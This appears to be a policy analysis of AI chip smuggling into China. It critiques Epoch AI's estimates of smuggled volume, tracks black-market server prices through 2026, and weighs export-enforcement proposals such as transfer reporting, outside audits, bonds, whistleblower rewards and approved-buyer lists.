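Epoch AI's median for this calculation is much lower, about 530,000, because it also discounts individual cases. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case went to China, and that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 processors apparently missing at Megaspeed did. Taking the midpoint of each range cuts the 282,000 alleged chips to about 190,000 and the final estimate to about 610,000. The rest of the difference probably comes from the shapes of the probability curves. At 25 per cent detection, a median of 530,000 means that Epoch AI in effect counts about 47 per cent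 of the alleged chips as delivered.

The detection rate matters even more:

| Share detected | Total if 80% of alleged chips arrived | Total if 47% arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 530,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 220,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 170,000 |

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on research on tax evasion, where the authorities detect about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where 33 per cent is detected. It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier deals. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the rate is 20 per cent or 50 per cent.

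Epoch AI also gives two different ranges for it. The main text has a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a footnote has 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5 per cent. The model probably used the footnote's range. If the distribution is lognormal, like others in the model, its median is the square root of the product of the range's endpoints, which is 24.5 for 10 and 60 but 28 for 10 and 80.

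Using a single detection rate for every case is a bigger problem. A scheme that moves billions of dollars' worth of servers involves many people and leaves many records, so investigators are more likely to find it than a reseller moving 50 chips. Dividing the Super Micro figure by 0.25 means assuming that three times that amount went unnoticed. Suppose instead that investigators find 80 per cent of the trade in very large schemes and 10 per cent of the rest. With the discounts for Super Micro and Megaspeed above, the total would be about 400,000, most of it from small schemes. These rates are also guesses, but they show that the total depends on how the smuggling is split between large and small schemes, as well as on how much of it is detected.

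### Two unproven cases

Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed accounts for 111,000. The other ten cases total about 30,000. More than half of those come from two entries, together worth $390 million, that appear to be the Singapore fraud case.

Because the formula multiplies every alleged chip by 3.2 (0.8 ÷ 0.25), removing a large case changes the total a great deal:

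| Cases included | Alleged H100-equivalents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All | 282,000 | 900,000 |
| All except Megaspeed | 171,000 | 550,000 |
| All except Super Micro | 141,000 | 450,000 |
| Neither Megaspeed nor Super Micro | 30,000 | 96,000 |

Willy Sun's guilty plea, which came after Epoch AI published, strengthens the Super Micro case but doesn't establish how many chips reached China. If only the $510 million of servers from spring 2025 did, Epoch AI's estimate for Super Micro would fall from 141,000 to roughly 29,000. Epoch AI uses a higher range because the indictment also alleges that most of what Company-1 ordered for the defendants went to China.

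Megaspeed is much weaker evidence, because its whole entry rests on the unexplained gap between Bloomberg's count of its processors and Nvidia's.

Even if both cases failed, 96,000 would not be the obvious estimate, because finding fewer large schemes could mean either that fewer exist or that investigators are worse at finding them than Epoch AI assumed. But Epoch AI's claim that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 seems too confident. If 47 per cent of the alleged chips arrived, the total exceeds 300,000 only if investigators and journalists have detected less than about 44 per cent of the trade.

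### Counting sellers inside China

The resale calculation multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each one sells, so it doesn't need a detection rate. Epoch AI took much of it from Grunewald and Fist. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The number of sellers is in line with newspaper investigations that found more than 70 distributors and nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI then adds chips that bypass these sellers, assuming that about 82 per cent go through them.

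The middle of those ranges, again on a multiplying scale, is about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips each:

75 × 1,565 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips in 2024

For 2025, the model uses a wider range for the number of sellers and allows for some very large ones during the H20 ban. The Financial Times had reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months. Over both years, the resale calculation gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

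Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces in late 2024 and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Only some sellers on one of the sites stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. If the other listings had similar stock, the total would be nearly 100,000 chips. But some listings were probably fake, and Grunewald and Fist treat the data mainly as evidence that a market exists. They also expect the largest deals to be negotiated privately, so the total could be too low as well as too high.

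*倒卖B300* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), follows a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August to look for servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. One evening he went to a hotel where an owner of some servers was supposedly staying, and found 40 or 50 people waiting outside. Everyone he asked was another middleman. After two months he had not closed a deal. If ten brokers offer the same server, a researcher who multiplies the number of brokers by a typical stock could count that server ten times. The sellers in the 2024 newspaper reports may have been more likely to have chips, since the rush into B300s came later, but few of them let reporters check their stock.

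### Combining the two calculations

Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 660,000. In each trial, Epoch AI takes a weighted average of one random draw from each of its two calculations. The diversion calculation, with a median of 530,000, gets more weight than the other, with a median of 700,000, because some of its cases rest on indictments with specific quantities. A weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000. The combined median is higher because the very large draws lie much further from the middle than the very small ones, so they pull the averages up.

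Averaging the two calculations also produces a narrower range than either produces alone, because a very high draw from one is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other. This narrowing is justified if the errors in the two calculations are independent, but they are only partly so, because five cases appear in both tables and much of the evidence for each table comes from news reports. Picking one calculation at random in each trial seems a better way to represent the uncertainty. It would have put the lower end of Epoch AI's range between 180,000 and 230,000 and the upper end between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

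### Earlier estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimated in June 2025 that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023 they had given a 50 per cent chance that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their estimate grew more than tenfold mostly because journalists had since found large deals.

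*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds a figure for 2025 and estimates the total through that year at 452,000 H100-equivalents. News of the Super Micro indictment raised the estimate for 2025 alone by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000.

The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges where available. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure from a number of chips.

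| Period | Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate as an H100, although some were probably weaker A100s. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's largely because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells, which made up about half of its total for that year. The two estimates are closer in number of chips.

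The three ranges overlap, but this is weak confirmation that any of them is right. ChinaTalk used CNAS's number for 2024, and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's resale model. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria for comments. Estimates that share a method, sources and advisers tend to share mistakes too. An audit of a random sample of Chinese data centres would test the estimates, but nobody outside China can carry one out.

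Epoch AI's estimate of a third also depends on what counts as China's computing capacity. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled chips make up about 25 per cent of the capacity inside the country, but 16 per cent if capacity rented abroad is included. ChinaTalk's central estimate for the rented chips is about a million H100-equivalents, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. Much of that renting was legal at the time.

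### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has disputed particular accusations and argued that smuggled chips are of little use. It told Pan and colleagues in April that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure" for large and complex systems, because Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted products. This argument concerns how well the chips work, not how many arrive. ChinaTalk is also unsure how easily other engineers can repair Nvidia's hardware, but Chinese buyers have kept paying high prices for it.

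The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) contrasts Jensen Huang's statement that China's military doesn't rely on Nvidia chips with the records that Costello collected. The statement and the records could both be accurate, since a military can buy some Nvidia chips without relying on them. If Nvidia's 2025 denial that anyone had diverted Megaspeed's chips is right, the second-largest entry on Epoch AI's list doesn't belong there. But since Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia no longer disputes that the trade exists.

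### Prices since the arrests

All three estimates stop at the end of 2025. The best evidence for 2026 is the price Chinese buyers pay for the chips, and it has risen sharply.

In 2024, smuggled chips cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States, and buyers waited only weeks for them, according to Grunewald and Fist. The premium was still small at the end of 2025, when a server with eight B300s cost about 4 million yuan ($590,000) in China and $500,000 in the United States. By late April 2026, the Chinese price had risen to about 7 million yuan. Four industry sources told Pan and colleagues that the black market had dried up after the Super Micro charges in March.

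The price passed 8 million yuan by June, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*, which cites the Financial Times. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that servers with five-year-old A100s had also tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. Caijing reported quotes above 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million) for a B300 server in October. In early November, before BIS announced its remote access rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the price at $2.8 million. By late November, sellers in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

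These are asking prices, and Caijing's account suggests that many of the people quoting them had no servers. Still, such a large price gap would be hard to sustain if chips moved easily into China. Rental prices also suggest that they do not. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reported on 3 December that the price of renting B300s in China had risen nearly 10 per cent since mid-November, while the American price had fallen about 7 per cent since October. Shenzhen resellers said they had run out of B300 servers and could offer only older models.

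None of this shows how many chips are still getting through, because demand grew quickly over the same months. Chinese models' share of the world's AI use, measured by the amount of text processed, rose from 5 to 32 per cent in the year to March 2026, according to a Morgan Stanley figure that Pan and colleagues cite. Chinese customs had also held up imports, and legal H200s were slow to arrive. If buyers had kept spending the same amount, a fivefold price rise would mean they bought a fifth as many servers. With demand growing this fast, the fall was probably smaller, and smuggling could even have increased. The prices are better evidence that smuggled supply didn't meet demand than that smuggling declined.

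The November rule may also have given smugglers more chips to buy. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers have offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Some will go to American or other lawful buyers, but the profit from smuggling has grown. In late 2025, a smuggler who bought a server at the American price stood to make less than $90,000 on it before expenses. With an American price of $550,000 and the $3 million resale price that 方 reports, the margin is now about $2.45 million, which leaves far more money for front companies, false papers and bribes.

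## Proposals to make sellers answer for resale

Reformers want to give sellers more reason to care what happens to a chip after they sell it. Some proposals would raise the penalty for diversion, and others would raise the chance of discovering it.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a diverter gains G from a deal, and with probability p the authorities take back that gain and impose an additional penalty F. The diverter's expected profit is (1 − p)G − pF, so diversion loses money on average only if F exceeds G(1 − p)/p.

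Grunewald and Fist cite a New York Times report of a smuggler who arranged an order worth $103 million. If the servers cost about $50 million, a figure assumed here for illustration, the profit would be $53 million. Suppose a smuggler who is punished loses that profit and also pays a fine. For smuggling to lose money on average, the fine must exceed $159 million if the chance of punishment is one in four, or $477 million if it is one in ten.

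Assuming that the money doubles was generous for 2024, when smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones, but it is modest now. In late 2026, a server costs about $550,000 in the United States and $3 million in China, so $50 million buys 91 servers that sell for $273 million. The penalty would then have to exceed about $670 million if the chance of incurring it were one in four, or $2 billion if it were one in ten.

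The law already allows a civil penalty of twice the value of the transaction, or $206 million for a $103 million sale. That is enough in the first example if the chance of punishment is above about 20 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that about 25 per cent of diverted computing capacity is discovered, but that includes cases known only from press reports. If four in ten discovered schemes led to a penalty, the chance of punishment would be 10 per cent.

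David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, has complained that companies too often treat its penalties as a "cost of doing business", according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). He has asked Congress to raise the fixed maximum per violation closer to the $1.2 million allowed under the arms export law. The higher maximum would matter only for chip deals worth less than $600,000, because BIS can already fine a company twice the transaction's value. BIS also wants ten years instead of five to bring a case, which would help more, given how slowly chip cases reach court.

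Fines don't deter a small reseller that can't pay them. Suppose it has $1 million left in its accounts and has already moved the $53 million abroad. A court can fine it $477 million, but the government will collect at most $1 million, so the deal is profitable even if punishment is certain. Grunewald and Fist note that someone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. Prison deters people without assets, but only if American police can reach them.

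A large seller is easier to deter. If a server builder makes a 10 per cent profit on a $50 million sale, it gains $5 million by not asking questions. If it has a one in ten chance of being caught, a penalty of more than $50 million would outweigh that gain on average. This is the main economic argument for moving liability up the supply chain, towards companies that can afford the fine and want to stay in business.

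### Penalties for ignored red flags

BIS can already fine some sellers without proving that they knew of a violation, but Grunewald and Fist report that it is reluctant to do so. In December 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's investigations subcommittee urged BIS to charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate red flags sufficiently. BIS could do this without a new law. Sellers would bear most of the cost, since they would need more compliance staff and would lose some orders.

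The proposal targets sellers who prefer not to know where their chips end up. A supplier subject to it would have examined Hao Global's $55.6 million order much more closely. The proposal might also have strengthened Super Micro's compliance team, because the board would have had more to lose by letting sales staff overrule the team.

Red flags are clearer in hindsight. An investigator who knows that the chips ended up in Shenzhen can find something odd about almost any order. Sellers who fear being blamed this way may turn away every new company, or every customer with a Chinese name. BIS could protect sellers that complete a fixed set of checks, such as confirming who owns the customer and seeing an electricity contract, but smugglers would then know which documents to forge.

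### Contracts that bind later buyers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, has described steps that some of its members took against smuggling to Russia. Grunewald and Fist list several of these steps, including contracts that forbid resale and regular audits of distributors' sales data.

A stricter contract would allow resale but require each buyer to impose the same terms on the next buyer, including the original supplier's right to inspect the chips. This would fill a gap in the EU's "no re-export to Russia" clause, which binds only the direct buyer. Companies would pay little beyond legal fees to add these terms.

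Enforcing it is much harder. The supplier normally has a contract only with its own customer, so if the fourth buyer breaks the terms, the third may be the only company able to sue, and it may be part of the scheme. In practice, the supplier's remedy is to cut off the distributor at the top of the chain, which works only if the supplier learns of the breach and is willing to lose the business. Grunewald and Fist doubt such measures would dramatically reduce smuggling, since most of it probably happens after distributors have sold the chips.

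Foreign law can also make it harder for sellers to identify end users. A specialist quoted by Kharon, a compliance data company, said exporters could until recently require a Chinese distributor to name its end users. Beijing has since told Chinese businesses to ignore some American sanctions, and the specialist expects cooperation to become harder. That would complicate licensed sales of H200s to China, which depend on Chinese buyers answering questions about their customers.

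### A duty to report every change of owner

Grunewald and Fist have drafted a rule that would require owners of controlled chips to notify BIS when more than 100 items under ECCN 4A090 move or change owner within three months and a foreign place or company is involved. By the end of the following month, the owner before the transfer would have to report each item's serial number, the new owner, the address and operator of the new site, and the dates. They modelled the text on an existing rule for thermal imaging cameras and think BIS could adopt it without new powers or a larger budget.

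The reporting duty would be useful even if an owner lied or failed to report. Suppose an honest distributor reports selling 200 servers to a company in Penang, which sends them to China. If the company reports nothing, BIS still has it on record as the owner and can ask to see the servers. If it invents a buyer, BIS can look for that buyer, and the false report is itself a violation. The reports would also give inspectors a register of chips and owners, which they now lack.

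Two details of the draft would leave much of the known smuggling unreported. ECCN 4A090 covers computers, so an "item" could be a whole server, in which case 100 items would hold about 800 accelerators and cost $28 million at Earthmade's price. Earthmade's order of 27 servers would not have reached that threshold by itself, nor would the 50 that Taiwanese prosecutors say went through Indonesia. The draft also leaves out sales between American companies. Lenovo would not have had to report its sale to Hao Global, and Hao Global was unlikely to report its own exports.

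BIS could lower the threshold to eight servers. It could also extend the duty to large sales inside the United States, but it might need Congress's help to do so because export law mainly covers goods that leave the country. Big sellers already record most of the information and could automate their reports. The heavier burden may fall on BIS, which would have to store the reports and act on them.

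*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that sellers apply for a licence before a sale, identifying the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. A violator could lose access to future shipments. Licensing would let BIS stop a bad sale before it happened, but every honest buyer would have to wait for a decision, a delay that reporting after the sale would avoid.

### Tracing chips through their papers

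*5G CATS* (2026) notes that investigators in the charged cases used shipping and payment records to reconstruct the diversion routes, but only months or years later. Avellar and Grunewald propose routinely doing something similar for a random sample of chips.

The checker first compares the licence or exception, the invoice, the purchase order and the end-user statement with the export declaration, to see whether the companies, quantities and destination match. The checker then uses the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading (the documents that travel with a shipment) and the receiving warehouse's records to confirm that the goods moved as declared. BIS, an outside auditor or the exporter's own staff could do this, and language models could read many of the documents. These checks are cheap and don't require anyone to enter a data centre.

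Checking ALX's $28.5 million invoice this way would have meant looking for proof that the supposed customer in Singapore had received the goods. If nobody had forged a receipt, the lack of proof could have raised suspicion without a visit.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low. Smugglers can forge papers, and an American auditor usually has no right to see a foreign reseller's records, so audits tend to stop at the first foreign sale. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) advises auditors to corroborate whatever the buyer supplies. Tracking data obtained directly from the airline is stronger evidence than a copy supplied by the exporter.

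### Outside auditors and who pays them

Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes using private inspectors because BIS has too few of its own to visit many data centres. Importers of certain goods would have to hire an audit firm accredited by BIS. The agency would approve the firm's inspection plan, receive reports of suspected violations and penalise a firm that failed to carry out its plan. Accounting firms could apply for accreditation, as could companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas that already inspect goods.

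Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' price. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit that may involve a flight and a test of working servers. Even at ten times that amount, inspections would cost only 0.05 per cent of the chips' price.

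The estimated risk of detection is much lower for a scheme that spreads its chips over many small sites, because auditors would concentrate on large ones. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need six to fourteen full-time staff to run the programme.

BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, or exempt audited buyers from the licence requirement. The exemption would suit honest buyers in the five countries covered by the November 2026 rule. For example, a hospital in Bangkok that wanted two servers could pay a few thousand dollars for an inspection instead of waiting for BIS to decide on a licence.

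Under this plan the importer pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to keep the importer happy. Grunewald's penalties would help, but an auditor can follow every step of an approved plan without looking very hard. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways a clothing brand obtained auditors for its suppliers' factories and found that the brand's own employees recorded more violations. This doesn't mean server builders should audit their own customers, because a clothing brand hires auditors partly to protect its reputation from bad suppliers, while a server builder may lose a sale because of its auditor.

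A better system would take the choice of auditor away from the importer. Importers could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and BIS could assign auditors at random and send a second team to recheck some of the sites. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a similar arrangement on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected polluted less. Smugglers can offer much larger bribes than factory owners, so the rechecks would matter even more for chips.

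Auditors would also have to visit more than once, because a single inspection soon after delivery would not catch a buyer who moves the chips later. Grunewald and Fist describe a case, first reported by The Information, in which a Malaysian broker helped a Chinese company set up a local shell company to buy about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. The broker rented space in a data centre so that the chips would be there if Nvidia's staff inspected it, and the chips went to China some weeks later.

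### Bonds that buyers lose if chips go missing

Some resellers can't pay fines, and a bond addresses this by having someone guarantee the money before the sale. American customs law already uses bonds this way. According to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About the New Customs Enforcement Realities* (2026), an importer normally can't get its goods released without a bond, in which a surety company guarantees that the government will receive any duties and penalties due.

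For chips, the buyer would obtain a bond before delivery. If the chips went missing within a few years, the surety would pay BIS and then try to recover the money from the buyer. The surety would therefore have its own reason to check the buyer's accounts and premises, and would probably refuse a company like Hao Global unless the company deposited most of the sum in advance.

The bond has to be large because BIS would collect only the bond, not the profit, if a foreign reseller diverted the chips and disappeared. It must therefore exceed G/p, the gain from diversion divided by the chance that inspectors notice the loss. In the example with a $53 million gain, that is $212 million if inspectors notice a quarter of the time. If they notice 95 per cent of the time, it is $56 million, which is still more than the $50 million price of the servers. At late 2026 prices the buyer would need a bond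 of about $235 million. A smaller bond would act as a tax on smuggling that some Chinese buyers would pay.

Honest buyers would have to pay for bonds too. If a surety charged 1 per cent a year, a bond for the full price of a $50 million order would cost $500,000 annually, and a young company might not be able to get one. Sureties have no good data on how often buyers divert chips, so they would probably begin by charging too much or refusing cover. BIS would also need rules for fires, thefts and lawful resale. A bond may be most useful for showing whether anyone will risk money to vouch for the buyer.

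### Rewards for whistleblowers

A large smuggling scheme needs many helpers. Willy Sun expected to use about 100 people to stage the fake servers in the Super Micro case, and any of them might have talked for enough money. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines BIS collects as a result of their information, or $20 million to $60 million on a $200 million fine.

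*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a bill that would require BIS to open a formal investigation of a credible report within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. Fines would fund the whistleblower programme. According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, foreigners would be eligible for awards, and BIS would pay an award only if it collected more than $1 million. Workers who suffered retaliation could sue their employers.

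Congress modelled the bill on a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) scheme that rewards people whose tips lead to penalties. The SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people since 2011. Because each award is 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty, Grunewald and Fist infer that the tips helped produce between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. IAPS's *Issue Brief* puts the total at over $6 billion for the past decade. Some of those penalties would have been imposed without a tip, so neither figure measures how much the rewards added.

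Because the reward depends on collecting a fine, an informant could earn a lot by reporting Super Micro but nothing by reporting a shell company in Hanoi. A warehouse worker there would also be risking a job, and perhaps more, because American protection against retaliation means little in Vietnam. BIS could pay for useful information even when it collects no fine, but it would need a budget for that, and the bill provides no new money. The lack of money could also make the 60-day deadline hard to meet if rewards attract thousands of weak tips.

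Grunewald and Fist also want Congress to allow *qui tam* suits, in which a private person sues a violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. The Justice Department could take over the case or leave the person to continue alone. A similar provision covers fraud against the government. Private suits accounted for about 70 per cent of those cases in fiscal 2022 and 90 per cent of the $2.2 billion recovered. In export cases, a suit could alert a smuggler during a secret investigation or force a company to defend itself against a competitor's guess. Courts could keep new suits sealed for a time, as they do in fraud cases.

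### The bills in December 2026

Senators introduced the whistleblower bill on 10 April 2025, and the Senate unanimously passed an amended version on 20 May 2026. It went to the House the next day, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), which records no later action. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version in April 2026. Unless the House passes the bill and the president signs it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

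The whistleblower bill could pass faster as part of the annual defence bill, but other measures have taken that route. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott cleared the last obstacle to attaching three export control bills to the defence bill. The article did not list the whistleblower bill among them. One of the three, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

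The Chip Security Act could give outside audits a legal basis. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one way to secure chips and gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the security requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic visits need not be random, which leaves smugglers time to prepare. The department could fix this by requiring surprise visits when it writes the rules.

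### How the proposals fare against known failures

The table shows how each proposal would apply to three kinds of failure: an American front company like Hao Global, a corrupt sales team like the one alleged at Super Micro, and a foreign reseller with no presence in the United States.

| Proposal | American front company | Corrupt sales team | Foreign reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for ignored red flags | Probably, if its accounts look wrong | Perhaps, by strengthening the compliance team | Only if its supplier fears BIS |
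| Contracts binding later buyers | No | No | No, though a supplier could cut it off |
| Duty to report transfers | Not as drafted; probably if it covered domestic sales | Partly, by showing where the servers should be | Yes, if an honest seller reports selling to it |
| Tracing papers | Perhaps, if it declares the export | Unlikely, if staff forge papers | Unlikely |
| Outside auditors | No, if it hides the export | Yes, if BIS picks the auditor and the auditor tests servers | Yes, if visits continue and the host country allows them |
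| Bonds | Probably, if they cover domestic sales | Partly, because the surety would check the buyer | Probably, if its supplier insists on one |
| Whistleblower rewards | Weakly, because it can't pay a fine | Yes | Weakly |

The other proposals depend most on the reporting duty. An auditor needs a list of the servers that should be on a site, and a surety needs an auditor to find out whether any are missing. The duty would do little on its own, because a report that nobody checks is no better than an end-user certificate. Extending it to large domestic sales looks especially worthwhile, because most of the reseller cases began with such a sale.

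### Industry's case against wider liability

Chip companies object to several of these measures for commercial reasons. Stricter checks reduce sales, because some honest customers will refuse to disclose their plans or won't bother with the forms. If Nvidia or a server builder adopts such checks alone, it may lose those customers to a less careful competitor. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the defence bill should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

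Grunewald and Fist reply that demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, so the company can sell to a trusted American customer any chips it doesn't sell to a doubtful one in Southeast Asia. This argument is persuasive while the shortage lasts, but less so for a regional distributor, which can't switch to American customers. A rule that applied to all sellers would at least stop careful ones from losing orders to careless competitors.

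Critics can fairly object that licences, bonds and long investigations before a sale cause delay. A data centre that has already paid for its building and power loses money each week that its servers are late. Transfer reports and audits need not hold up a shipment, because owners would report a transfer after it happens and auditors would mostly visit after delivery.

Buyers may also turn to other suppliers. Even the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, accepts that broad restrictions "drive demand for Chinese alternatives". In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist estimated that the best restricted American chip had two to three times the performance of the best Chinese one, so few buyers would have switched to avoid an annual inspection. More might switch to avoid a bond worth as much as their servers, especially if Chinese chips improve.

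The most difficult objection is to liability without fault. If Nvidia had to pay whenever one of its chips reached China, however carefully it had checked the buyer, it might stop supplying small resellers, which would hurt the universities that buy through them. Nvidia would also have a reason not to look for missing chips, since finding them would prove it liable. BIS could weaken that incentive by fining a seller much less if it reports a loss promptly and can produce the serial numbers, and keeping the full penalty for a seller that waits for investigators to find out.

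## Proposals to limit who may buy and to track each chip

Fines and audits may make a reseller more careful, but the reseller still chooses the buyer. BIS could instead rely less on resellers by having someone else approve buyers in advance or by getting evidence of a chip's location from the chip itself.

### Selling only to approved buyers

Erich Grunewald has proposed requiring large buyers of AI chips to pass a formal approval process. Small orders would be exempt, and everyone else would rent computing instead of owning chips.

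BIS already has a model for the approval process. Since 2007 it has given some foreign companies the status of "validated end user", which lets them receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. A company that wants this status tells BIS who owns it and what it will do with the goods, and agrees to inspections.

BIS extended the scheme to data centres in 2024. Avellar and Grunewald note that these data centres must keep inventory logs and send BIS a report twice a year, while the ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Inspectors can therefore check the servers at an approved data centre against its logs.

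The existing scheme rewards buyers that seek approval, but a company without approval can still apply for an ordinary licence or buy where no licence is needed. Grunewald's proposal would require approval to own many chips.

Distributors would be a convenient place to enforce that condition because a few large ones, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply many small resellers. They could refuse to release a big order until the buyer's name appeared on the approved list. The reseller could still find the customer and install the servers, but it would no longer decide whether the customer was trustworthy.

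Such a list would probably have stopped Janford Realtor and Hao Global, because they had little to show an examiner. But the list would have to cover sales inside the United States, since both were American companies buying from American sellers.

### What approval would not catch

The two largest entries in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions are Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, and Super Micro's customer Company-1. Together they account for about 89 per cent of the list's 282,000 H100-equivalents. Both bought servers on the scale of a big data-centre operator, the type of company that would apply for approval, and neither looked like a two-person shell company. Company-1's allegedly false leases might have helped it qualify for approval.

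If BIS had approved either company, its suppliers would have had even less reason to ask questions. But BIS would have received an inventory every six months and could have inspected the sites as a condition of approval. How well approval works therefore depends largely on what BIS does after it approves a buyer. Avellar and Grunewald rate even enhanced checks on a customer's identity and ownership as only moderately effective, and note that such checks can't show what the customer does after the sale.

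A Chinese laboratory that can no longer buy servers through a reseller might instead rent them from an approved company under another name. The approved company would then have to work out who the real customer was, as the reseller did before. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors check how much computing a cloud provider has supplied to its customers, but nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls.

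So approval would shift some of the risk of evasion from resellers to cloud companies. That is still an improvement, because there are fewer cloud companies to supervise and they can cut off a customer that turns out to be lying, while a reseller can't take back a server that is already in China.

### The cost to small buyers and small countries

Whether renting is a fair substitute for buying depends on how much a customer uses the chips. At $2.50 per chip per hour, renting a server with eight accelerators around the clock costs about $175,000 a year. At that rate, rent would exceed the $280,000 purchase price after about 19 months, so a laboratory that uses its server constantly would probably prefer to buy. A laboratory that needs the server only a fifth of the time would pay about $35,000 a year, which makes renting the better deal.

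Some customers can't easily rent chips, whatever the price. A hospital may have to keep patient records on its own premises, and a defence ministry won't want to train its models on a company's machines. An exemption for small orders would help the hospital, but the ministry might need more chips than the exemption allowed.

The scheme would also favour companies that already have lawyers, audited accounts and a record with BIS. Most of the early approvals would probably go to large American cloud companies, which already benefit from the exception for US firms in the November 2026 rule. With fewer competitors, these companies could charge more. A new local company might struggle to get approved without existing customers, who could be hard to attract before approval.

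In a country with no approved firm, everyone above the exemption would have to rent computing power from abroad. Their data would leave the country, and a change in American policy could cut them off. BIS has withdrawn approvals for policy reasons before. In August 2025 it announced that it would end the validated status of chip factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. Governments that dislike this dependence may buy Chinese chips instead. BIS could reduce the problem by setting a deadline for its decisions and approving at least one local company in each friendly country that has a suitable applicant.

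### How small orders add up

The size of the exemption matters because companies can split a large order to stay within it. The AI diffusion rule exempted any buyer that received no more than 26.9 million TPP of chips in a year, or about 1,700 H200s. Two companies could have split Hao Global's order for 2,400 boards and each stayed within that limit.

A much lower limit would be harder to exploit, but not impossible. If each buyer could have only one server with eight accelerators a year, a smuggler who wanted 1,000 accelerators would need 125 buyers. A shell company can cost only a few thousand dollars, so 125 of them might cost about $500,000. At late 2026 prices, 125 B300 servers would bring in a profit of more than $300 million. The eight-server order in the Taiwanese case suggests that smugglers may already pay attention to such limits.

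No single reseller could spot the pattern if the 125 orders went to different resellers. Someone would need to see all the small orders together and look for shared owners, addresses, payers or delivery companies. Small buyers could be exempt from approval but still have to register their names and the chips' serial numbers, which would take a university a few minutes.

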